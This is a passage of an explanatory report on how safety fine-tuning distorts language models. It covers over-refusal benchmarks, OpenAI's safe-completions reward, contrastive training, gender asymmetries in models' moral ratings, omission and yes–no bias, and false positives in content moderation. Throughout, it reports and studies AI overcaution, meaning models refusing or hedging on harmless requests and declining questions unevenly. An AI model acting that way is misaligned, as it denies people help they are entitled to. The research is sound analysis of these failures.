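| | UpSafe | 60.19% | 9.70% | 30.11% |
| MORBench, English | Original | 96.50% | 0.60% | 2.90% |
| | After safety fine-tuning | 87.60% | 0.20% | 12.20% |
| | UpSafe | 90.50% | 3.60% | 5.90% |

UpSafe, the researchers' own method, adds specialised components to a few of the model's layers. On OR-Bench, it mostly turned full refusals into partial ones, since the model fully answered only slightly more prompts than it did after plain fine-tuning.

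Supervised safety tuning raised full refusals from 26.23% to 39.88%, but all six of these models had already been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the original 26.23%. Preference training may well have contributed, as with Anthropic's 2022 model, which seemed to grow more evasive as reinforcement learning went on. In both experiments, models were trained to refuse harmful requests without enough examples of what they should still answer, and developers can make that mistake in either supervised tuning or preference training.

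### Judging the reply instead of the request

OpenAI responded by changing its safety training, which had taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The new training bases rewards on the safety of the reply, so a model can answer part of a sensitive question or answer it in general terms.

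Training begins with supervised examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one model scores each reply for safety (s) and another for helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Some invented numbers show the effect:

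| Request | Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Harmless | Full answer | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Borderline | Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Borderline | General answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Borderline | Detailed, risky answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

A flat refusal now earns little, even on a borderline request. But the method depends on the model that scores safety, so over-sensitivity could return through its scores. If that model gave the full answer to the harmless question a safety score of 0.1 because of its topic, the reward would drop to 0.09 and the flat refusal would earn more. A refusal with good alternatives also counts as helpful, and if it earned h = 0.5, it would beat the full answer whenever the answer's safety score fell below about 0.56.

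OpenAI tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, which differed only in whether they received the new safety training or the old. On roughly 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users, the new version was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest. Its safe replies were slightly more helpful on harmless prompts, and on malicious ones their helpfulness score was more than one point higher on a four-point scale. On 620 biology prompts, including harmless ones that resembled harmful ones, helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety. Human reviewers who compared the two versions on prompts about illegal activities found the new one more helpful 53% of the time and the old one 30%.

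The researchers report helpfulness scores instead of refusal rates, so these results do not show how many mistaken refusals the method prevented. A flat refusal scores 1 on their scale, while a refusal with safety advice scores 2 and one with useful alternatives can score 3. The large gain on malicious prompts therefore came from better refusals, and the gain on harmless prompts, where over-refusal occurs, was small. The two versions also differ in their supervised and reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how much the new reward contributed.

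OpenAI's main example is a request for the technical details of igniting fireworks. Its earlier model o3 answered in full, while GPT-5 declined to give figures and pointed to professional standards. GPT-5 was therefore less helpful to someone planning a legal display. The training method reduces flat refusals, but OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter summary of the work, acknowledges that it also makes models more conservative about potentially unsafe content even when they comply.

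### Separating look-alike prompts

Lu and colleagues tried to fix the problem earlier, before a model learns to refuse. They start from the observation that training a model to refuse one prompt, x, also changes how it responds to another prompt, x′. To a first approximation,

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how similar the two prompts are for the purposes of training. It is large when the parameters that most affect the model's output for x also strongly affect its output for x′. In tests with 25 prompts of each kind, K was high between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, and it stayed high throughout ordinary safety fine-tuning. When K is high, a model that learns to refuse the harmful prompts will also learn to refuse the look-alikes.

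Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The classifiers treated 100 OR-Bench prompts that draw mistaken refusals much like harmful ones. This is weaker evidence that the models cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart, because the harmless training examples were everyday instructions and the classifiers may have learned only to detect alarming subjects. They might have learned a finer distinction if the examples had included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

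Lu and colleagues added a stage of *contrastive training* before ordinary safety fine-tuning to teach the model to represent harmless and harmful prompts differently. They used XSTest's 250 harmless prompts and 500 harmful prompts from Anthropic's HH data. In one of the model's middle layers, the training pulls the representations of prompts from the same group together and pushes the two groups apart, giving the most weight to the pairs that are hardest to separate. The later layers stay fixed during this stage.

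The researchers also prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that making the two groups less similar in the middle layer reduces an upper bound on K. Reducing the bound doesn't guarantee a smaller K, but they also found that the measured K between harmful prompts and look-alikes fell substantially.

The table compares three approaches: safety fine-tuning alone, the same fine-tuning with XSTest's harmless prompts added to the data, and contrastive training followed by fine-tuning. PHTest is another set of machine-written harmless prompts.

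| Model | Training | Refused, OR-Bench hard set | Refused, PHTest | Safe replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Fine-tuning | 28% | 25% | 72% |
| | With look-alikes added | 31% | 25% | 77% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 17% | 14% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuning | 66% | 20% | 95% |
| | With look-alikes added | 47% | 17% | 95% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 29% | 9% | 94% |
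| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | 41% | 15% | 93% |
| | With look-alikes added | 41% | 15% | 91% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 15% | 10% | 91% |

Contrastive training cut refusals on both tests in all three models, with little or no loss of safety. Adding the look-alikes to the fine-tuning data helped much less, so how a model is trained on these prompts seems to matter, not just whether they are included. The comparison is slightly uneven because the contrastive stage also used 500 extra harmful prompts. Contrastive training did even better on XSTest itself, but the models had been trained on those prompts.

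The contrastive stage lowered Llama 3's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 45% to 39%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the two larger models' replies to ordinary instructions won about 46% of comparisons after contrastive training, where 50% would mean no difference. The three models still refused between 15% and 29% of OR-Bench's hard prompts after this stage. Lu and colleagues tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters. They followed the contrastive stage only with supervised fine-tuning, so it is not known whether the separation would persist after preference training.

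## GPT-4's judgments about harm to women and to men

Over-sensitivity to a topic can also distort the answers that a model does give. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) asked GPT-4 whether various wrongs would be acceptable if they prevented a nuclear apocalypse, and its answers depended heavily on whether the victim was a woman or a man. They attribute this to fine-tuning, meaning post-training methods such as RLHF. Capraro cautions that current models may behave differently from those tested, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases*.

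### The dilemmas

GPT-4 rated each act from 1 ("strongly disagree" that it is acceptable) to 7 ("strongly agree"). The researchers started a new chat for every run, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

| Act to prevent a nuclear apocalypse | Runs per question | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harass | 50 | 1.00 | 3.34 |
| Abuse | 20 | 1.00 | 4.20 |
| Torture | 20 | 4.25 | 4.74 |

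GPT-4 answered 1 in all 50 runs about harassing a woman. It also answered 1 in every run about abusing a woman except one, when it gave no rating. Its ratings for "sacrificing one person", with no gender stated, averaged 3.61 over 50 runs. A general lean towards "no" would lower the ratings for men too, so it would not explain the gap.

Anyone who followed these ratings would protect women from lesser harms by allowing greater ones, which defeats the value the ratings seem to reflect. GPT-4 rated torturing a woman more than three points more acceptable than harassing her, though torture is a far graver harm. It also found it more acceptable to sacrifice a person, who might well be a woman, than to harass a woman. And refusing to harass one woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse would let women die along with everyone else.

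It is hard to imagine how harassing someone could stop a nuclear war, so Fulgu and Capraro also wrote a more coherent story. A bomb disposal expert can disarm a nuclear bomb only with biological markers from an innocent person in a nearby café. To get them, the expert must kidnap the person and use violence to cause extreme stress. Fulgu and Capraro varied the gender of both characters and ran each version 20 times. They report two of the averages below, and the other two are calculated from the differences they give.

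| | Victim is Adam | Victim is Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew uses violence | 3.85 | 1.75 |
| Amanda uses violence | 6.40 | 3.10 |

GPT-4 therefore mostly approved when a woman hurt a man and mostly disapproved when a man hurt a woman.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly to rank the wrongs by severity, the gender gap disappeared, and it never ranked a wrong differently for women and men. In 18 of 20 runs it put sacrificing a person first, followed by torture, abuse and harassment. In the other two it put torture first.

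### Guessing who wrote a child's sentence

In a companion test, Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to imagine who had written 40 short, misspelt phrases in the style of a schoolchild. Half contained a feminine stereotype, such as a favourite doll, and half a masculine one, such as a Superman figure. The researchers scored how often the answers went against the stereotype, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). GPT-4 scored 0.04 on the feminine phrases and 0.31 on the masculine ones, so it attributed masculine phrases to girls much more often than feminine phrases to boys. The gap was wider in GPT-3.5 (0.05 and 0.54) and slightly narrower in GPT-4o (0.03 and 0.25).

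Fulgu and Capraro suggest that developers have encouraged models to place girls in traditionally male roles but not boys in traditionally female ones. When they questioned GPT-3.5's answers, its explanations sometimes mentioned "diversity", but a model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence about its training.

If GPT-4 simply answered "girl" when in doubt, the same asymmetry would appear, because that answer is never wrong for a feminine phrase. GPT-4 attributed "My favorit color is blue!" to a girl every time, though blue is only a weak clue that the writer is a boy. The test did not include gender-neutral phrases, which would have revealed such a default. The default, if it exists, may itself come from post-training.

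### The argument for fine-tuning

The main rival explanation is *moral chivalry*, the human tendency to protect women from harm more than men. A model could learn this from ordinary text before any tuning. Fulgu and Capraro give four reasons to prefer fine-tuning as the cause:

- Chivalry should make every kind of mistreatment look worse when the victim is a woman. But the gap was 3.2 points for abuse, which is central to debates about gender equality, and only 0.49 for torture, which is not. The torture gap was not statistically significant.
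- People seldom judge a lesser harm to be worse than a greater one. In a survey they cite, only 13% of participants considered rape worse than homicide.
- If the ratings reflected GPT-4's explicit view of the wrongs, its direct ranking should have matched them. It differed on harassment and abuse, but not on torture and sacrifice.
- In an earlier human study by Capraro and Sippel, the gender of the person making the decision did not affect moral judgments. GPT-4's sensitivity to it is therefore unlikely to come from human writing.

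Preference training could plausibly have this effect through shortcut learning, if raters consistently rejected replies that condone abusing women.

However, GPT-4 could have picked up a gap between women and men for abuse, but not for torture, from pretraining alone. The text that base models learn from contains many debates about the abuse of women and overwhelmingly condemns it, whereas torturing someone to stop a bomb is a stock example in ethics, with arguments on both sides. The contrast between abuse and torture is evidence that GPT-4 is not uniformly more protective of women, but it does not show whether the gap came from pretraining or post-training.

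The bomb story also weakens the claim that the victim's gender doesn't affect GPT-4's judgments about torture. Kidnapping someone and hurting them to extract something comes close to torture, yet the victim's gender changed the rating by 2.1 points when Andrew did it and by 3.3 when Amanda did. GPT-4's ratings may have depended more on the word "torture" than on the act.

The direct ranking is also hard to interpret. It put women and men side by side, and post-training could have taught GPT-4 to be even-handed when the comparison is that obvious, whatever caused the uneven ratings elsewhere.

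The researchers had no base version of GPT-4 for comparison, so they could not run even the minimum test for a side effect of tuning. They also used only one wording for each question. Fifty runs of one prompt show how consistently GPT-4 answers that prompt, but not how it would answer a reworded one. The significance tests treat every run as separate evidence, so they rule out only random variation between runs. Twenty runs are too few to show that a gap is absent, since the published figures are compatible with a torture gap anywhere from about −0.3 to 1.2 points.

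### Replications on newer models

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, put the abuse and torture questions to ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026, aiming for 50 runs of each. Three models gave the same rating every time: Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always answered 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7. These are the averages for the other seven:

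| Model | Abuse, woman | Abuse, man | Torture, woman | Torture, man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |

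All seven models rated abuse as more acceptable when the victim was a man, although the difference was not significant for Mistral. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed an extreme form of GPT-4's reversal, rating the torture of a woman as fully acceptable but her abuse as unacceptable. But GPT-5.5, from the same developer as GPT-4, had a gap of more than four points for torture as well.

The average gap across the ten models was 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture, which fits the original argument. Part of that difference may come from the scale, since several models rated torture at or near the maximum for both genders, which left little room for a gap.

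Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 16 of the 50 times it was asked about abusing a woman, and Gemini declined eight questions about women, but neither model declined any questions about men.

When guessing writers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral showed the original asymmetry, three models showed the opposite one, and five showed neither. The two original findings did not always occur together, although they should tend to if a single push for inclusion had caused both. Qwen3.6 had the largest gap for abuse but the opposite asymmetry in guessing writers, and GPT-5.5 had large gaps for both harms but no asymmetry in guessing writers. Bolzoni and Capraro now consider moral chivalry in the training data a possible cause, though they cannot confirm it.

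Their replication again used one wording per question. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, used ten wordings per question, listed the scale in both directions, and added four emergencies to the apocalypse, such as a pandemic and a hostage crisis. The test covered six *decision models*, which are language models built to return probabilities for a fixed set of options so that software can act on them. The table shows how many points more acceptable the models rated each act against a man than against a woman, averaged over the five emergencies. It also includes GPT-4's original results for comparison, which cover only the apocalypse.

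| Model | Harass | Abuse | Torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | 2.34 | 3.20 | 0.49 |
| pplx-decider | 1.99 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| Jev | 1.65 | 1.44 | 1.08 |
| granite-switch | 1.26 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| clef-flash | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Kev | 1.09 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| d1 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The gap ran in the same direction in every model, for every act and in every emergency, so the original wording alone is unlikely to have produced GPT-4's gap for harassment. In four of the six models, the gap for torture was at least slightly larger than the gap for abuse, the opposite of what Fulgu and Capraro's argument predicts.

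The result for the mixed-gender story did not replicate in the six decision models. GPT-4 had rated Amanda's violence against Adam 4.65 points more acceptable than Andrew's against Anna, but that difference was between 0 and 0.88 points in these models.

Havinga also tried eight phrases with no gender clue. When forced to choose, clef-flash answered "girl" 85% of the time and granite-switch 82%, so some models do default to "girl". All six models usually chose "can't tell" when it was an option.

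### Before and after tuning

Havinga provides some of the missing evidence from base models. Kev's developer built it from Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which already rated harassing a man 0.59 points more acceptable than harassing a woman. In Kev the gap was 1.09 points. The base model was unreliable, often changing its answers in the writer test when the options were reordered, and the uncertainty ranges of the two gaps overlap. Kev's extra training taught it only to make decisions, with no fairness aim, so Kev provides little evidence about RLHF. Still, a gap in a base model shows that preference training need not be the original source, though recent pretraining text may include replies from tuned chatbots.

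Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, studied how models respond to people who describe their own bad behaviour. They wrote 1,298 scenarios, each in one version with a male narrator and one with a female narrator, and had Gemini 3 Pro analyse the replies of ten models. The replies put the full blame on men more often than on women, by 23 percentage points in conflicts between partners and about 6 points in public conflicts. They also compared a small Qwen3 base model with its tuned versions, and report that tuning often amplified the harsher language towards men.

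The larger gap in the scenarios about partners may partly reflect concern for female victims, because changing the narrator from a woman to a man also changed the victim from a boyfriend to a girlfriend. In the public scenarios only the narrator's gender changed, so they are a better test of harshness towards men.

If human preference data consistently favoured women, reward models should lean that way too. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found no such pattern on WinoGender, a test of gendered language about occupations. Of 16 reward models, six leaned male, four leaned female and six leaned neither way. The test does not cover violence, so a narrower bias could still exist.

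### Group preferences in other dilemmas

The Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) gave 52 models between 5,000 and 50,000 of these scenarios each, varying the gender, age, number and other traits of the people at risk. They measured how much each trait changed a person's chance of being spared. For gender, a score of 0 means no preference and a positive score means a preference for sparing women.

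GPT-4 favoured women much more strongly than people did, scoring 0.4 compared with about 0.1 for people. GPT-4o scored 0.1. Several small Llama models favoured men, including some tuned for chat. GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.5 in March 2023 to 0.2 in January 2024. If those versions shared a base model, later tuning reduced the preference for women, so post-training can either strengthen or weaken it.

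In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) ran 50,400 trials on four closed and five open models. In two of the four dilemmas, the model chose which of several people to help, for example by rescuing one from the sea. In the other two, it chose whom to harm, for example by throwing someone out of a sinking hot-air balloon. The closed models tended to favour people described as "feminine" over those described as "androgynous", while the open models had no strong gender preference.

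Across both groups, models tended to favour people described as "Black" or "disabled", as one might expect from training for inclusion. But they also favoured good-looking people and disfavoured those described as "yellow", which such training would not explain. Some choices depended on the scenario. In the balloon, models mostly sacrificed the person in luxury clothing or the 70-year-old, but in a car with failed brakes they mostly hit the modestly dressed person or the eight-year-old. Xu and colleagues used one wording per dilemma and tested only finished products, with no base models for comparison.

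Models' treatment of non-binary people offers some support for Fulgu and Capraro's explanation. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) had nine models judge whether statements such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" were fair, changing only who the statement was about. The models tended to favour non-binary people and disfavour men. Modern efforts at inclusion would predict this pattern, but traditional chivalry, which protects women, would not. Those efforts could have influenced the models through post-training or recent web text.

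In more practical decisions, the preference for women is much smaller. Havinga asked the six decision models 70 yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or prioritise a patient for a kidney transplant, and varied the person's gender, age and race. Five models favoured women over men, but the average probability of a favourable answer differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Changing the person from a man to a woman altered between 1% and 3.5% of the decisions.

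## Moral advice that favours inaction and "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested whether a model's moral judgments depend on how a choice is presented. The chatbots in their study favoured doing nothing. Most also favoured the answer "no", even when a rewording had reversed what "no" meant. Cheung and colleagues also compared a base model with its tuned version. Fulgu and Capraro, who tested whether a model's moral judgments depend on who gets hurt, could not do this for GPT-4.

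*Omission bias* is a preference for doing nothing, in which harm from an action counts as worse than equal harm from inaction. Psychologists have long documented it in people. *Yes–no bias* is a tendency to favour either "yes" or "no" regardless of what the answer means.

### One dilemma worded two ways

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the difference with a simple dilemma. You are on an important call, and your roommate has a serious problem. The question can name either choice:

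| Question | Model that always favours inaction | Model that always answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Do you leave the call to help? | "No" (stays on the call) | "No" (stays on the call) |
| Do you stay on the call rather than help? | "Yes" (stays on the call) | "No" (leaves to help) |

The first question can't tell the two biases apart, because both produce a "no". The second can.

Suppose a model advises staying on the call 90% of the time under the first wording and 60% under the second. The 30-point gap measures yes–no bias. The average of 75% is free of that bias, because the model advises staying by answering "no" to one wording and "yes" to the other.

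That average may still reflect a view that the call matters more than the roommate. A second version of the dilemma can test this. In it, the call hasn't begun and you are already sitting with your roommate, so doing nothing means helping. If the model then favours the call only 35% of the time, again averaged over both wordings, the 40-point drop is omission bias.

### The first three studies

The first study gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to 285 people from a representative US sample. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes 13 of them as moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, in which the best overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule. The other nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, in which self-interest conflicted with the common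 good.

In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. They did so whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so strict rule-following doesn't explain the result.

The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems, but figures from 404 Media suggest that this was partly omission bias too. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none.

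The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The models again favoured inaction, and most also favoured "no", while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The abstract of an earlier preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception to the "no" bias.

The third study used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and compared the models with 491 participants. The gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

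### Three versions of Llama 3.1

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, Meta's chatbot version, and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, but the other two did not.

People show omission bias, so a model could have learned it from human writing, but then the pretrained version should have shown it too. Centaur helps to rule out the explanation that any further training would skew a model's answers in this way. Cheung and colleagues therefore conclude that both biases probably arise when developers tune models as chatbots. Maier told Dolan that asking people to rate replies, a common way to align models, is not enough to detect or avoid such biases.

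However, the experiment can't show that those ratings in particular are the cause, because it tests Meta's chatbot post-training as a whole. It also covers only one model family.

A base model can also look unbiased because its answers are noisy. If it answered almost at random, it would recommend each option about half the time under every wording, and both measures would be near zero.

Preference training could plausibly cause these biases, since raters may penalise advice to do something risky more than advice to leave things alone. But Li and colleagues' PPO-trained models moved strongly towards "yes", so training on human preferences does not always push a model towards "no".

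### Separating the verdict from the word and its position

When a question ends with "Answer yes or no", a model that answers "yes" approves of the act, writes the word "yes", and picks the option listed first. A preference for any of these would change the answer, and swapping the question for its opposite doesn't show which preference was responsible.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied them separately. The experiment used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them with story texts copied word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models answered them in 23 configurations, with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of about 1.35 million trials. The design has three main parts:

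1. The model says whether it approves of an act and, in a separate request, whether it opposes it. Each question appears with "yes" listed first and with "no" listed first.
2. The model answers the same questions with neutral labels, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. Huang also swaps the labels' meanings and their order. Any remaining pull must be towards the affirmative or negative verdict itself.
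3. The model rates how acceptable the act and its alternative are on number scales, with no yes or no involved. The difference between the two ratings gives its stance.

For the first part, define the gap as the share of answers that favour the act when doing so takes a "yes", minus the share when it takes a "no". A model with no yes–no bias has a gap of zero. Then

gap with "yes" listed first = word effect + position effect

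gap with "no" listed first = word effect − position effect

The word effect is half the sum of the two gaps, and the position effect is half their difference. With "yes" first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a gap of −0.91, meaning it favoured the act 91 percentage points less often when that required a "yes" than when it required a "no". Its word effect was −0.70 and its position effect was −0.21, so its gap with "no" first must have been about −0.49.

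The table shows three models without reasoning. Negative numbers mean a pull towards the word "no" or the option listed last, and a positive number in the final column means a pull towards the affirmative verdict. Luna's position effect is calculated from the two figures before it.

| Model | Gap, "yes" first | Word | Position | Affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
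| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models had the largest gaps, and almost all of the effect came from the answer word and its position. With neutral labels, neither model clearly preferred to approve or to reject. Luna would pass an ordinary test with swapped questions, but with neutral labels it tended to give whichever answer meant "yes". A bias against the word "yes" may have hidden this tendency in the ordinary test.

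Luna's result depends on the wording. Huang's main test changes only one word, "approve" to "oppose". When Huang instead replaced the whole question with one about the opposite course of action, as Cheung and colleagues had done, the effect shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The effects were largest in dilemmas where a model rated the two choices about equally, and disappeared where it strongly favoured one. A set of easy dilemmas could therefore make a susceptible model look unbiased. Reasoning reduced some effects but not others. It moved Sonnet 4.5's gap 0.70 closer to zero but barely changed Luna's.

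Huang also let the models state a decision in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. According to both classifiers, about 97.5% of the replies committed to one of the choices. The results agreed well with the number ratings (median correlation 0.87), so these models gave fairly consistent moral answers when the format didn't force a yes or no.

### Which of the original findings survive

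Cheung and colleagues' practical warning that rewording a yes-or-no question can reverse a model's advice still holds. Every configuration in Huang's test showed at least one effect of answer format.

Most of the chatbots that Cheung and colleagues tested leaned towards "no", but some newer chatbots lean towards "yes". Claude Sonnet 5 had a small gap in favour of "yes", and GPT-5.4 mini had a gap of 0.19 in the same direction at low reasoning effort.

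Huang's results also make it hard to read a "no" as moral caution, and tests outside ethics support that view:

- *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave negative answers more often to yes-or-no questions than to multiple-choice questions that tested the same facts.
- *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a preference for "no" when models judged whether a text was positive or negative in tone.
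- *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the human tendency to agree with survey questions. It found no general tendency of this kind. In English, turning neutral A/B questions into yes-or-no ones raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model.
- *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found a lean towards "no" on plain questions in all 48 combinations of model and language. When the question itself contained a negation, the lean changed direction in 19 of them.

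A habit of this kind can still be a side effect of chatbot tuning, but it would affect how models answer questions in general and harm moral advice among other things. Huang tested only finished chat models, so the study is not evidence for or against the comparison of Llama versions.

Omission bias is separate, and Huang's main analysis doesn't test for it. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models for it on 218 scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, you have hit a deer with your car and badly injured it. In the first version, a friend is waiting for your word, and the question is whether you will have the friend put the deer down. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop them. Answering "no" to both means doing nothing both times, although the deer suffers in the first version and dies quickly in the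 second.

The share of scenarios with two "no" answers ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Larger models had lower shares than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, for example, the share was 49.1% at 8 billion parameters and 11.0% at 70 billion.

These figures can't separate omission bias from yes–no bias, because "no" means inaction in both versions. A model that answered "no" to everything would score 100%. The rates also depend on the choice of scenarios. Lee and colleagues kept those where a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher gave conflicting answers. The average rate on these was about 30%, compared with 17% on a random sample from the full pool.

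Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering reduced the number of double "no" answers. Some of these became consistent choices, but others became double "yes" answers, which are just as inconsistent. Lee and colleagues did not examine how the bias changes during RLHF or other stages of training, so the only evidence on its origin is still the comparison of Llama versions.

### Other moral verdicts that change with format

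Option labels, like yes-or-no questions, can distort moral tests. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an earlier Moral Machine study with a small chat version of Llama 2. The model had to choose between two accident scenarios labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". With these labels, it appeared to prefer sparing men and to prefer swerving over staying on course, which is the opposite of omission bias.

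Oh and Demberg then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the 50,000 scenarios. The model either gave no valid answer or almost always chose "(B)", and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed. When they kept the original labels but swapped the scenarios, the model strongly preferred "Case 1" whatever the content.

A preference for a label can look like a moral preference if the scenarios are unevenly distributed across the labels. If "Case 2" more often spares women, a model that tends to choose "Case 2" will seem to favour women. Oh and Demberg found this kind of imbalance in the original data. With balanced data, some models showed no significant preference on several traits.

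*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested how several kinds of change affected four models' verdicts on the same moral conflicts. Superficial edits to the story had little effect, while changing the point of view had a large effect. Changing how the researchers asked for the answer, such as whether the model had to give its verdict before or after its explanation, reversed the most verdicts.

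Format can also make models appear to differ. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save several, which they saw as evidence of a "utilitarian turn". Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with four models and several wordings, asking each question 100 times.

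The test used two standard dilemmas. In the first, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a footbridge into its path. The table gives the share of "yes" answers:

| Wording | Lever, GPT-4o | Footbridge, GPT-4o | Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | Footbridge, o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
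| Original ("Should I…?") | 14% | 0% | 7% | 2% |
| "No" listed before "yes" | 14% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Dilemma described in full | 100% | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99% | 0% | 92% | 53% |

GPT-4o's apparent reluctance to pull the lever under the original wording came mostly from refusals and unclear answers (69% of responses), not from saying "no" (17%). Counting only "yes" answers would have made those refusals look like a moral preference for inaction. When Himmelreich described the dilemma in full, GPT-4o said "yes" every time, as often as the reasoning model o3-mini.

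Two of the wordings differ slightly in meaning, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. GPT-4o-mini's jump to 92% on the footbridge question is therefore not necessarily inconsistent. The full description is a fairer test because it keeps the original question. GPT-4o never answered "yes" to the footbridge question under any of the four wordings, so some verdicts do stay the same when the wording changes.

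Even the same question can get different answers over time. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original lever question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later. The model version was the same, and Himmelreich suspects OpenAI had changed its safety filters in between.

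## Labelling hateful and toxic text

Content moderation also relies on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a comment is toxic. Online platforms use language models to answer them, and researchers use the same models to label text for study. A chatbot that avoids a sensitive subject may spare someone offence, and the user can usually rephrase the question. But a classifier is meant to describe text accurately, so labelling a harmless comment as hateful is an error, and it may lead a platform to delete the comment.

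### What false alarms cost

Suppose 500 of 10,000 comments are hateful. A model flags 475 of them, so its *recall* is 95%, but it also flags 1,900 (20%) of the 9,500 harmless comments. Only 475 of its 2,375 flags are correct, so its *precision* is one in five. The model labels 81% of all comments correctly, but a model that never flagged anything would get 95% right.

The harm is greater if the false alarms cluster. Suppose 1,100 of the comments mention a particular religious group, and 100 of those are hateful. The model makes the same number of errors as before, but now flags 60% of the harmless comments that mention the group:

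| | Mention the group | Other comments | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1,100 | 8,900 | 10,000 |
| Hateful comments | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Correct flags | 95 | 380 | 475 |
| False flags | 600 | 1,300 | 1,900 |
| False positive rate | 60% | 15% | 20% |
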